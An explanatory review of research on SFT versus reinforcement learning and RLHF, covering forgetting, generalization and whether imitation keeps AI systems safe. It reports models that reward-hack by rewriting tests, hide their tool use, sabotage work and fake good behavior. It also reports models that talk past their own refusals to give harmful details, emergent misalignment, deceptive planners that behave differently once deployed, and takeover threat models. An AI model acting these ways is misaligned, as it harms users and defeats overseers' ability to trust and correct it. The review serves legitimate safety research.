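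The human-written solutions lowered every score in the table and cut the coding score by almost half. They answered the same math problems but were often short and left out steps. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to their low quality. That is plausible, but these were also the only solutions written by people, so a style unfamiliar to the model could also explain it. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about human demonstrations, which rarely record every false start and check.

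Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Too much training still did harm, but mainly when the team combined 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate. Model size also mattered. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long, as if it had only learned to imitate the style of reasoning.

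The same training, SFT on long reasoning, also made the models comply with harmful requests much more often. They would begin with a warning, justify helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. This rationalizing appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep working around obstacles, including their own refusals.

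In a comparison using the same problems and number of updates, SFT beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests. However, the two methods used unequal amounts of computation and information. SFT learned from a stronger model's full solutions, while reinforcement learning relied on rewards for the model's own attempts.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, trace part of the gap to which examples each method learns from. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's weight in training is its advantage,

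$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where $r_k$ is its reward and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get −0.6. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO therefore skips the examples that are too hard for the model. SFT learns from every example, and its loss is largest where the model gave the right answer a low probability.

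The team sampled eight answers to each training example and called the example hard if all eight were wrong. They trained models to name objects in photos and to locate objects from descriptions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on hard photos raised its accuracy on similar photos from 78% to 85%, but lowered accuracy on artistic pictures of the same objects from 57% to 43%.

They then compared four ways of training on the full collection:

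| Training | Photos like those in training | Average of four unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples only | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 61.1% |

The paper gives the last average as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%. Dropping the hard examples was enough for SFT to score higher than reinforcement learning on average, in a fraction of the training time. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on one of the four unfamiliar tests, and with a smaller model it scored higher on both tests of locating objects.

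Hard examples were only 13.5% of the photo data, but adding just 5% to an otherwise filtered set lowered the score on the artistic pictures by 3.7 points. Hard examples also produced larger updates throughout training. The harm resembles that from teaching a model facts that are new to it, which also came from examples that were hard to fit.

This automatic filter probably wouldn't work with a learned reward, because reward models give graded scores. Four equally bad answers might get 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of 0, 1.4, −1.4 and 0. The model would learn almost as strongly from noise in the reward model as from a real difference between right and wrong answers. Developers using RLHF would have to filter out such prompts themselves, but anyone collecting human demonstrations could use Lu and colleagues'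 filter directly if a program or a person can check the answers.

### What SFT forgets

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with SFT and with reinforcement learning. Its math score rose from 40% to 69% with SFT and to 71% with reinforcement learning. But its score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 78% to 30% with SFT and only to 76% with reinforcement learning.

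A model may still have the knowledge after such a collapse. The test has five options per question, so guessing scores 20%. A different base model scored 20% before reinforcement learning on math and 50% after. Math problems are unlikely to have taught it common sense, so it probably became better at using what it already knew. Shi and colleagues also found a small set of internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Amplifying them in the base model improved its performance.

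### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a simple rule for how much a model forgets. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. Forgetting then depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts $x$ from the new task. The rule is convenient because developers can measure this distance without testing any old skills.

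Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings on math, science questions, tool use and a robot task. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than SFT. The reward was pass or fail, and there was no KL penalty that could explain the result.

To test the rule more carefully, they built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network receives a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The task therefore has many perfect solutions. They first trained the network on both this task and recognizing items of clothing, then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

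For SFT, the researchers picked one of the many correct ways to label the digits, while reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. Forgetting followed a single curve as a function of the KL divergence, whichever method or labels they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation, while changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the large language models, the curve explained 71%.

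The advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the solution it finds. Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially gives 60% to "4", 5% to each other even digit and 20% to odd digits in total. Rewarding every even answer removes the odd ones and scales up the rest, so "4" rises to 75% and the other even digits to about 6% each. In general, if the original model succeeds with probability $p$, the nearest policy that always succeeds is at a distance of

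$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log p$$

This is 0.22 for the example. SFT on data that label every 4 as "0" is just as correct by the rules of the task, but it moves the policy a distance of $-\log 0.05$, or 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest perfect policy. (The proof uses the opposite direction of KL from the rule. On the digits, that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.)

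If forgetting depends on distance from the original network, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when given the right data. The team calculated the labels that solve the digit task while staying as close as possible to the original network. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. So imitation doesn't inherently cause forgetting, but demonstrations from another source can move a model much further than the task requires.

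For real tasks, nobody knows the ideal demonstrations. A person who writes answers for a language model has no reason to choose the wording closest to what the model would write. An easy way to approximate the ideal is to sample answers from the model and train on the correct ones. On the science task, repeating this with fresh samples preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Training on both right and wrong answers, all from sources other than the model itself, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

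### How fresh the data must be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but weaker support for the KL rule. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including math and safety. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the demonstrations. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points.

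| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss on others | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Their SFT runs lasted only two passes, so some of these losses might have been the kind of dip that Ren and colleagues saw, but that is unlikely to explain all of them. When the team tried ten passes, a low learning rate reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same performance on the new task, and a high rate often caused severe forgetting.

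Dropping the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates caused about as little forgetting. The benefit came mainly from training on the model's own current outputs, though these didn't have to be completely fresh. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but drawing new samples at the start of each pass nearly eliminated it, and this takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

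Across these experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. A smaller Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 35 points on other tasks at a KL of 39 but only 29 at a KL of 48. KL separates reinforcement learning from SFT well but is much worse at ranking SFT runs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills.

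Chen and colleagues show with a simple simulation that whether reverse KL or forward KL causes more forgetting depends on the starting policy. This may explain why reinforcement learning forgot less in their results, although it should forget more if reverse KL favors one kind of output and forward KL covers them all. If the policy is a single bell curve over an old skill, it has to move or stretch to reach a new one, and forward KL causes slightly less forgetting. If the policy already has a second, smaller peak near the new skill, reverse KL can shift that peak and leave the old one alone. A pretrained language model is probably more like the second case. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new skill was far from both peaks.

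### Forgetting under human feedback

RLHF also trains on the model's own outputs, so it should share some of this protection. Still, Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at some public language tasks during RLHF, a decline often called the alignment tax. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that mixing the original pretraining objective into RLHF substantially reduces this decline.

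The proof behind RL's Razor doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a pass-or-fail reward. Under that assumption, training stops changing the policy once every answer passes. A learned reward has no such stopping point, since some other answer can nearly always score a little higher. Without a penalty or early stopping, the policy keeps changing, and in the experiments on over-optimization its KL from the starting policy sometimes reached hundreds of nats. If forgetting does grow with KL, optimizing too hard against a reward model could damage unrelated skills as well as the quality of the answers.

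### Unfamiliar prompts and lost variety

The most direct evidence on RLHF and unfamiliar inputs comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, who compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. RLHF did better on new kinds of input, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. But its outputs were much less varied than those of SFT.

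This is better evidence about RLHF than the card-game and robot experiments, because training used a reward model learned from preferences. It is also narrower, because summarizing a news article after training on Reddit posts is a smaller change than applying a new rule. *RLHF Deciphered* likewise reports that RLHF models handle new prompts well but concentrate on a few likely answers.

Some theory covers the easier case of new prompts from the same source. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on how much worse a policy does on such prompts than on its training data. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover those features well. It doesn't address a reward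 model that fails on unfamiliar answers.

The harm from lost variety depends on how people use the model. Suppose one model writes a usable slogan 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Another always writes the same slogan for a given product, and that slogan is usable for 60% of products. The second model is three times as likely to give a usable slogan to someone who asks once. For someone who asks for ten slogans and picks the best, the first model supplies a usable one 89% of the time, and the second 60%. A test that scores one answer per prompt would miss the second model's disadvantage.

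Narrower outputs can also make a model's probabilities less informative. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, pretrained models are often well calibrated (answers they give a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time), but RLHF can shift too much probability onto the most likely answers. A developer who uses those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check may then select too few.

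## Staying close to human behavior as a safeguard

Forgotten skills and repetitive answers make a model less useful, but some researchers worry more about systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They consider imitation the safer way to train such systems. They argue that people rarely do catastrophic things and a good imitator rarely does what people wouldn't, while a system that maximizes a reward can get more of it by exploiting any flaw in how the reward is defined.

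In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this view for the case of human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from one. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

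### How well the premises hold

Harmful acts are rare among people, but a widely used model acts far more often than any person. If one in a million demonstrated answers contains instructions for serious harm, a perfect imitator that writes a billion answers will give such instructions about a thousand times. Users can raise that rate with prompts like the ones that precede harmful text.

A language model also imitates many people at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it learns from almost everything people have written, so it can draw on more knowledge than anyone has, and that it can use fast search tools and run as many copies. Each step of a plan might look human even though the whole plan is beyond any human's ability. The historical record is also less reassuring than it seems because nobody has had the power to take total control, so demonstrations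 can't show what people would do with that power.

Whether a good imitator avoids what people wouldn't do depends on how it extends their behavior to new situations. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a system trained to copy human decisions would probably learn something like the planning behind them. It might learn to plan without human limits, because "achieve this goal" may be a simpler rule than "achieve this goal the way a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the demonstrations, and that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from seizing every available resource to ensure success.

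A network might also contain a planner that has its own goal and imitates people during training so that training doesn't change it, then behaves differently in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would be useful only for passing on the output of the part of the network that predicts people. A fixed connection could do that just as well, so training should replace the planner with one. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and they have no experiment to support it.

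The evidence that optimizers exploit flawed rewards is much stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes cases ranging from padded answers and made-up reasoning to agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. For reward hacking to become catastrophic, an agent would also have to plan far ahead and be able to take control of its reward. RLHF for a chatbot usually scores one answer at a time, so the policy gains little from long-term planning. The contrast with imitation is therefore greater for long-running agents than for chatbots.

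### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behavior

Imitators can generalize bad examples much further than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 did so about half the time after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

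The apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model may be learning what sort of assistant would slip flaws into someone's code, then imitating that assistant in other contexts.

It is unclear how often this would happen with human demonstrations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal across 12 open models. In addition, most of the datasets that cause it are synthetic. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people and also found broad misalignment, but the models gave incoherent answers as well, so the result may partly reflect a general decline in their abilities.

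Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect if a model learns to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested both imitation and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o imitated 6,000 examples of code that cheated its tests, for example by skipping them, and a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The paper reports that this cheating, known as reward hacking, caused some misaligned behavior. As o3-mini learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a version that didn't cheat became less deceptive.

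*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reviews two later results. In one, a model that had learned to cheat in a company's real coding environments went on to sabotage work and fake good behavior. In the other, after a short warm-up, reinforcement learning with a language model as grader caused stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples. But some models have learned many ways to cheat at coding through reinforcement learning and shown almost no misconduct elsewhere. In all these cases, the reward came from programs or other models, not from people.

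The reward model in RLHF can be corrupted too. Puri and Prakash trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better, then tested them on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B favored the harmful answer.

| Training data | Language model before training | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model after training |
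|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial pairs | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 95.5 |
| Medical pairs | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |

The reward model had started at 0%. It lost only about five points on a standard benchmark, so a developer who checked only that benchmark might have used it to train other models. The comparison with SFT is imperfect because the team scored language models by the probability they assigned to each answer, not by the text they generated. When the SFT models generated their own answers to general questions, 1.2% to 8% of those answers were misaligned.

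A KL penalty can help keep a model from becoming generally misaligned when it is trained on a narrow bad behavior. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn only the narrow behavior if the loss includes a KL term. Without it, they tend to learn general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss on the training data and is more robust to small changes in the model. But developers can't rely on tests alone to confirm that a remedy worked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three proposed remedies that reduced or removed the problem on existing tests, and found that it can still appear when the prompt contains particular cues.

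### Whether imitation can compete

Even if imitation is safer, developers may not stick to it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepted that an agent that imitates well-behaved people closely enough should also behave well. But it expected imitation to be less competitive than other methods in the longer term, since an imitator can hardly outperform its demonstrators. It suggested using imitators as research assistants to help make other methods safe.

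Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop a similar plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They would use language models only to predict what people would write, and never what another AI system would write, because that system might be dangerous. They estimate that this approach could achieve at most what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. That is a high limit, and they hope it would be enough to help align the next, more capable models.

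The approach also has drawbacks below that limit. People divide a hard problem into parts that suit people, and a model might do better with different parts. The prediction loss also makes a model use some of its capacity to predict synonyms and formatting. A model that predicts what a helpful person would say will say that it is a person if a user asks.

A company that accepts these drawbacks may lose to one that doesn't, so the plan gives developers a reason to add reinforcement learning, and most have. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor of people after RLHF. The question for current systems is therefore how much protection remains after developers train an imitator further with reinforcement learning.

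### Close to the imitator, far from the person

RLHF includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy that imitates people. If the reference policy never takes an action, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, so the penalty rules that action out completely. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that this protection is much weaker when the reference policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do.

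In the two-outcome counterexample, a person never presses a certain button. A finite number of demonstrations can't establish that with certainty, so an imitator presses the button 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that also presses it 1% of the time.

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = -\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = 0 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{person}) = \infty$$

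Behavior cloning makes the first quantity small, and the RLHF penalty makes the second small, but neither limits the third, which is the one that matters for safety. If pressing the button earns a high reward, the policy can press it every time with a KL divergence of only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

### Why new events loosen the constraint

One might expect more demonstrations to solve this, since the imitator would become surer that the person never presses the button. Cohen and colleagues prove that this doesn't work for situations that have never come up. Their imitator is an idealized one that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights on what the person did. The proof goes as follows:

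1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and pick an event that hasn't happened yet.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens, then switches to earning as much reward as possible.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward and a number needed in the search for a high-reward policy, plus a small constant.
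4. The second program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Because both make the same predictions until the event happens, no amount of earlier data changes that ratio.
5. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the second kind of program at a total cost of at most about $\Delta \log 2$ nats.

If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the switch would incur a one-time penalty of at most 14 nats, whether the policy then ran for a hundred steps or a million.

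More demonstrations help only because simple events stop being new once they have occurred, so the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe. The length of that description grows extremely slowly. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

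The theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy exists within the KL budget, and training may not find it. The result is a concern only if the reward is flawed enough that near-optimal behavior is harmful and the agent is capable enough to discover that behavior. The idealized imitator is also impossible to build. A real network might rule out strange behavior that this imitator would allow, or allow behavior that the imitator would rule out.

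### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a policy to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. A program scored how positive each of these replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy tried to maximize the total over a conversation of 256 tokens. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference over the whole conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

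With 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the program gave each of these a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are so short that many of them fit into one conversation. The policy used much of its 20 nats on the first few. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies, so continuing used almost no more nats. With 10 nats, the policy did this less consistently. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model the better teacher 89% of the time against the 20-nat policy and 85% against the 10-nat one.

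A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens in one in 22,000 conversations into something that happens every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent in even one in 22,000 conversations, so the policy was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences. Developers who track only the average KL per token could miss a switch to silence, because one early switch barely changes the average over a long conversation.

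The experiment used a single base model and an automatic reward that was easy to exploit, so it provides little evidence of how often RLHF fails in this way. It also did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies should be simple because a short program can search for them, since silence is simple for other reasons.

### Limiting every outcome

A KL budget limits an average, so it can allow a large rise in the probability of a single bad outcome. With 4.6 nats, a policy can raise a one-in-a-million outcome to 38%. Quantilizers, which Taylor studied in 2016, limit every outcome separately. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely each was to begin with. No output can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely:

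$$\pi_q(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $q = 1\%$, the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome can rise to at most one in 10,000, but the policy only does about as well as the best 1% of what the reference policy already does. The quantilizer also has to choose among whole plans. If it chooses separately at each of ten steps, the probability of a full trajectory can rise by a factor of up to $100^{10}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

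Quantilizers don't remove the differences between the imitator and the person, though. If the imitator presses the button 1% of the time and pressing earns the most reward, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ presses it every time.

### Asking when unsure

That gap exists because an ordinary imitator has to give some probability to actions it can't rule out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) propose an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help when its models disagree. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model of a driver brakes 70% of the time and steers 30%, and another does each 50% of the time. The imitator brakes with probability 50%, steers with probability 30% and asks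 for help with probability 20%.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause is also unlikely under the imitator, although the bound is loose. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time.

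One experiment tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, the imitator asked for help about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker, because its limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is around $10^{50}$ for this example if all the candidate models start out equally likely. The proof also requires one of the candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person.

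This imitator would make a better reference policy for reinforcement learning. Because it never gives an action more probability than the person does, a policy's KL divergence from it is at least as large as the policy's divergence from the person. Any limit on divergence from the imitator therefore also limits divergence from the person. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to the person pressing the button, the policy can't press it under any finite limit.

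The drawback is that the plausible models may disagree so much that no action is allowed, in which case someone must be available to help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues say that no leading language model is trained to reflect this idea. An ensemble of ordinary imitators could approximate this one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the model that matters.

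*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to an agent that does maximize reward. The agent considers enough models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan whose reward is highest in the worst of them. It defers to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor and rarely defers. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even one its designers never thought to forbid.

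This agent could outperform people, but it is intractable to compute, and its guarantee applies to useful new events as well as harmful ones. For example, the agent would have to wait for the mentor to try an effective new treatment first.
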